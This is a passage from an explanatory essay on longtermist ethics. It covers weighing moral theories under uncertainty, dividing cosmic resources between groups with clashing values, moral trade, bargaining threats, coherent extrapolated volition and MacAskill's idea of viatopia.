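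Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views are easygoing, but they set aside views on which some futures can't be ranked, and they concentrate on how good futures are impartially. A supporter of the preference view may care about something narrower. If she counts only the wishes of people alive today, a common-sense utopia might satisfy most of those wishes, since most people want good lives for themselves and their families much more than they want distant galaxies. So the preference view can be easygoing or fussy, depending on whose wishes we count, and so can the flourishing view, depending on whether a second galaxy of music is worth as much as the first.

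### Comparing moral theories

Someone who isn't sure which theory is right has to weigh the theories against each other. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, gives an example with three utilitarian theories. They differ on whether there is a limit to how good or how bad a future can be.

| | No limits | Limits on good and bad | Limit on good only |
|---|---|---|---|
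| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

If we think each theory is equally likely to be right, we might average their scores. Common-sense utopia then gets about 0.533, which makes it as good as a 53 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise.

A hypothetical cautious plan has a 5 per cent chance of the best future, a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. Averaging the three theories gives the cautious plan about 0.53 and the ambitious plan about −333, because the possible −10,000 in the last column outweighs all the other values.

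But we chose to give the best future a score of 1 on every theory, which the theories don't require. We could instead say that the theory with no limits and the theory that limits only good agree about how bad suffering is, since both treat twice as much suffering as twice as bad. We then multiply the whole first column by 10,000, so that the worst future scores −10,000 on both theories and the best future scores 10,000 on the theory with no limits. The cautious plan now averages about 167 and the ambitious plan about 1,667, which reverses the verdict. By the essay's own reckoning, equalising variances makes the two plans nearly equal, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

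If we give the best future a score of 1 on every theory, a discovery about distant galaxies can greatly reduce a theory's influence over whether we should cure a disease, which seems absurd. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. On a theory that sets no limit on value, this made the best possible future more than a billion times better. If that future's score stays at 1, curing a disease must now score less than a billionth of what it did before, so the theory loses almost all its influence over whether we should cure it.

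Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that theories with no limits should have more influence when we choose between futures that are all better than extinction. If so, a person who is only partly convinced by a fussy theory may still have to be fairly fussy. Someone who gives the preference view and the flourishing view a 50 per cent chance each has the same problem as a planner with one settler and one paperclipper, because she needs a common scale and neither view provides one.

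### Dividing the galaxies

In their 2021 paper on super-beneficiaries, Shulman and Bostrom compared three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 per cent and super-beneficiaries the rest. For a utilitarian who wants as much well-being as possible, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary people, it might be more than 90 per cent as good as keeping everything, because even 0.01 per cent of a very rich future civilisation's resources would be far more than humanity has now. A person who doesn't know which side is right therefore loses very little by choosing the third policy.

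The policy works because satisfying human wants takes few resources compared with what is available. If a settlement of *g* galaxies gives the settlers *g*/(*g* + 1) of everything they could hope for, one galaxy gives them half and 99 galaxies give them 99 per cent. If the settlers take 99 galaxies and the paperclippers get the other 20 billion or so, the paperclippers lose only about one two-hundred-millionth of their possible paperclips. Both sides then get at least 99 per cent of what they want, even though each thinks the other's project is worthless.

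The result is very different if both sides are linear. If the settlers and the paperclippers each get half the galaxies, each side gets half of what it wants. However the galaxies are divided, these two percentages can't add up to more than 100. Tossing a coin for all the galaxies would give each side the same on average as an even split. Sharing is still better than war, though. If fighting would ruin 40 per cent of the galaxies and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect only 30 per cent of what it wants.

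Suppose 100 units of resources could make either ten people or 10,000 lamp minds. If a supporter of the flourishing view and someone who counts satisfied agents divide the resources equally, the result is five people and 5,000 lamp minds. The supporter of the flourishing view gets half of what she hoped for. The other gets at most 5,005 satisfied agents, counting the people as satisfied, which is also about half of the possible 10,000.

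The two sides might do better with something that both value. People who want music and friendship, and have plenty of both, are flourishing and have what they want. If we count only what existing people want, a society of such people could be close to the best future on both views. But if we count the number of satisfied agents, it is a very poor use of resources, since the same resources could support far more lamp minds.

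Sharing can fail completely when one side objects to what the other does with its part. Suppose a cruel group wants to fill its galaxies with minds in agony, and the settlers think a galaxy of agony is ten times as bad as a galaxy of their own civilisation is good. If the cruel group gets a share *s* of the galaxies, the settlers value the result at (1 − *s*) − 10*s*, which is negative when *s* is more than one eleventh. They would value an equal division at −4.5, so they would think it better for everyone to die out.

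People can object to dividing the universe even if neither side does anything cruel. A conservationist who wants the whole universe to stay untouched gets nothing from a treaty that leaves him half of it. Someone who wants as much untouched space as possible gets half, and someone who cares only about one forest can get everything he wants. Nozick's framework of separate communities best suits people who, like him, care only about a particular place.

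Supporters of the preference view care about everyone's wishes, so they can't ignore the other half of the universe. If people in the flourishing half lead excellent lives but long for something else, that frustration matters to them as much as frustration in their own half. Supporters of the flourishing view can ignore the paperclips more easily, unless they think wasting half a universe is a tragedy in itself.

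### Moral trade

People can often do better than an equal division if they care about different things. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in people's moral views, and gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will give up meat and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something they think is worth more.

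Even people with opposing goals can benefit from a trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. Both can prefer this deal even if each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca would then see the two original donations as a net gain of $500 for her side, so she should still accept if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

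The settlers and conservationists could make a similar deal over a region that is half forest and half barren rock. Suppose a conservationist gets 0.9 of what he wants if the forest stays untouched and 0.1 if the rock does. A settler gets 0.6 of what she wants from building on the rock and 0.4 from building on the forest land, which she would have to clear. If they each take half of the forest and half of the rock, they both get 0.5. If he takes the forest and she takes the rock, he gets 0.9 and she gets 0.6.

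Ord notes that economists already include moral preferences when they talk about trade, but that very little moral trade happens. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc argues that even Democrats and Republicans could gain from well-designed agreements, because those agreements depend on their differences. A person torn between two sets of values can also make a kind of trade with herself. In another of Ord's examples, Alex wants to visit Paris but worries about the carbon emissions. He flies and pays to offset twice the carbon he emits, which is better for him than staying at home and, by his own moral standards, also better for the climate. Someone torn between the preference view and the flourishing view could similarly look for plans that improve on the present by both standards.

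Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill's follow-up to their earlier essay, argues that future people will trade much more. Some groups may care most about the solar system while others are happy with distant galaxies, and some may want their share now while others are willing to wait. Very capable AI negotiators could easily find good deals and draw up contracts that nobody can break. If most people don't care how artificial minds fare but could treat them well with little sacrifice, the few who do care could pay the majority to do so.

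These arguments helped make MacAskill more hopeful. In 2022 he thought that, if humanity survived, the future would on average have less than 1 per cent of its possible value. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

People with linear views usually gain little from trading with each other, however clever the negotiators are. People with similar ideals may find it harder to trade than people with very different ones. Suppose Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, and no ceremony can honour both. Claudia cares mostly about nature, so either of them could trade with her more easily. Great wealth may also make people harder to satisfy. Once they have everything they can use, they may turn to desires that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a rival.

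Trade treats all values alike, but like other bargaining it favours people who start with more. It leaves out those with nothing to offer unless somebody buys things for them, as Victoria did for the animals. The settlers and the paperclippers could also make a deal that suits them both but destroys the conservationist's forest. And if one view is correct but hardly anyone with power believes it, trade does little to improve the future by that view's standards. For this reason, Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about a few people gaining most of the power, and about majorities banning things that a minority values highly.

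### Threats

Bargaining can also make things worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he may think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

Suppose Bob controls half the universe and values what he can do with it at 0.5. Alice threatens to use 1 per cent of the universe to torture animals. Per unit of resources, Bob thinks this is 100 times as bad as his own projects are good. If she does it, he loses 1 and ends up with −0.5. If he gives her four fifths of his share, he is left with 0.1. Giving in therefore looks better to him once he believes her threat. But if people know that he gives in, more of them will threaten him.

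The paperclipper is much harder to threaten in this way because it thinks nothing is worse than having no paperclips, while someone who cares about suffering always has worse outcomes to fear. The supporters of flourishing may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried a threat out.

In the second Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill find that if people do carry out some threats, a future worth more than 0.5 is likely only on a narrow range of views. These views put an upper limit on value, apply it after subtracting bads from goods, and don't weigh bads much more heavily than goods. If nobody can make destructive threats, trade gives good results on many more views, though still not on most linear ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that we should try hard to prevent such threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifices.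 They say that they haven't studied the problem closely, and that people who do are reluctant to publish because explaining how threats work may encourage people to make them.

### Would people agree if they thought for longer?

The two sides would have less need to trade if reflection led them to agree. Most people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. AI advisers could correct people's factual mistakes and give them the equivalent of millions of years to think.

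People's agreement today isn't strong evidence that this would happen, since health and wealth are useful whatever someone wants. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles even a slight difference in direction would leave them far apart.

If there are objective moral truths, reflection might lead people to them, but they might seem so alien that nobody would want to act on them. To illustrate, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. If there are no such truths, it's hard to see why people would come to agree. Even two people who become hedonistic utilitarians would still have to agree about exactly which experience is best and which physical structures produce it most efficiently.

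Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for a machine that would carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" also depends on how far people would agree. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed, and it would need more agreement to go ahead with something than to hold back.

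The proposal is neutral about what people want, since the machine has no list of good things. But it starts from human wishes, so animals and artificial minds matter only as far as people would care about them on reflection. It is therefore a version of the preference view that counts only the idealised preferences of humans. Beauty and friendship would have a place in the future only if people still wanted them after reflection. A supporter of the flourishing view might accept this because she expects people to see what is valuable when they think clearly, but she would be taking the risk that they don't.

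Doing nothing when people disagree isn't neutral either. Suppose that after long reflection, eleven people want to settle the region and care about nothing else, while ten want paperclips and think a wilderness is half as good. They still disagree, so the machine leaves the region wild. This gives the settlers nothing and the others half of what they want, though wilderness was nobody's first choice. The designers could have the machine divide the region instead, but then they would be choosing a rule for people who hadn't agreed on one.

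### Viatopia

MacAskill suggests that we aim for viatopia rather than directly for an ideal society. Viatopia is his term for a state of society from which we are likely to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The risk of catastrophe would be very low, and people with many different moral views could thrive. They would make major decisions after careful thought and avoid closing off good options before they understood them.

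Moorhouse and MacAskill compared a near-best future to a small, distant island that humanity is trying to reach by ship. Since they expect us to miss the island, a reader in the *Better Futures* discussion thread suggested that we work on improving the ship, so that it moves steadily into better waters. This is good advice while people agree about which waters are better, and nearly everyone wants to cure diseases and end extreme poverty. After that, the settlers and the conservationists will want to steer in different directions, and improving the ship won't resolve their disagreement.

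Viatopia suits both views better than coherent extrapolated volition does, because it doesn't require anyone to decide yet whether the best future satisfies preferences or contains the most flourishing. But it isn't neutral. The paperclipper already knows what it wants and has no use for a long period of reflection. People who want to live among the stars in their own lifetimes would have to wait for the sake of later generations, and on a preference view that counts only existing people, their desire to go now is a strong reason not to wait. Conservationists give up the least, because the galaxies stay wild during the period of reflection.

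We seem to lose few physical resources by waiting. Toby Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that, because the universe is expanding, about one five-billionth of what we could reach becomes unreachable each year. A thousand years of thought would therefore lose us about one part in five million. Even a supporter of the linear view should gladly accept that loss for a slightly better choice.

### Can goodness compete?

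Carlsmith raises a further problem in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*. Even if the two sides started with fair shares that both had agreed on, those who care about love, beauty and joy might lose ground over time to those who care only about gaining power and resources.

Suppose the settlers and the paperclippers begin with equal wealth, and whatever a group reinvests doubles each century. The paperclippers reinvest everything and put off making paperclips until the end. The settlers spend a tenth of their wealth each century on concerts, schools and parks, so it grows by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2. After ten centuries they have about 26 per cent of the total, and after fifty they have about half of 1 per cent. They are still far richer than when they started, so if they are easygoing they may not mind, as long as the paperclippers leave them alone. But if their view is linear, they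 have lost nearly all the unclaimed galaxies.

A natural reply, which Paul Christiano has discussed as the strategy-stealing assumption, is that the settlers can do whatever the paperclippers do to gain resources. They can reinvest everything, claim their galaxies, and hold the concerts later. People who care about the distant future also have good reason to save, so patient altruists may gain resources relative to everyone who spends now.

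But some goods can't be postponed. The settlers' children need schools while they are children, and a society that gives up music for five thousand years may no longer want it afterward. The conservationist can't copy the paperclippers, because competing for the wilderness would use it up. A group that refuses to threaten others is also at a disadvantage against one that will.

How much this matters depends partly on how long the competition lasts. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever arrives first could keep them almost forever. The competition would then be fairly short, and the settlers would only have to put off their concerts until it ended. If attackers have the advantage, no share is safe, and the settlers would have to keep competing indefinitely.

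The groups could agree on their shares before anyone sets out and create an authority to enforce the agreement. An authority strong enough to stop the paperclippers from breaking the treaty would also be strong enough to take the conservationist's galaxies. He would want to know who was going to run it and whether they saw any value in leaving a galaxy empty.
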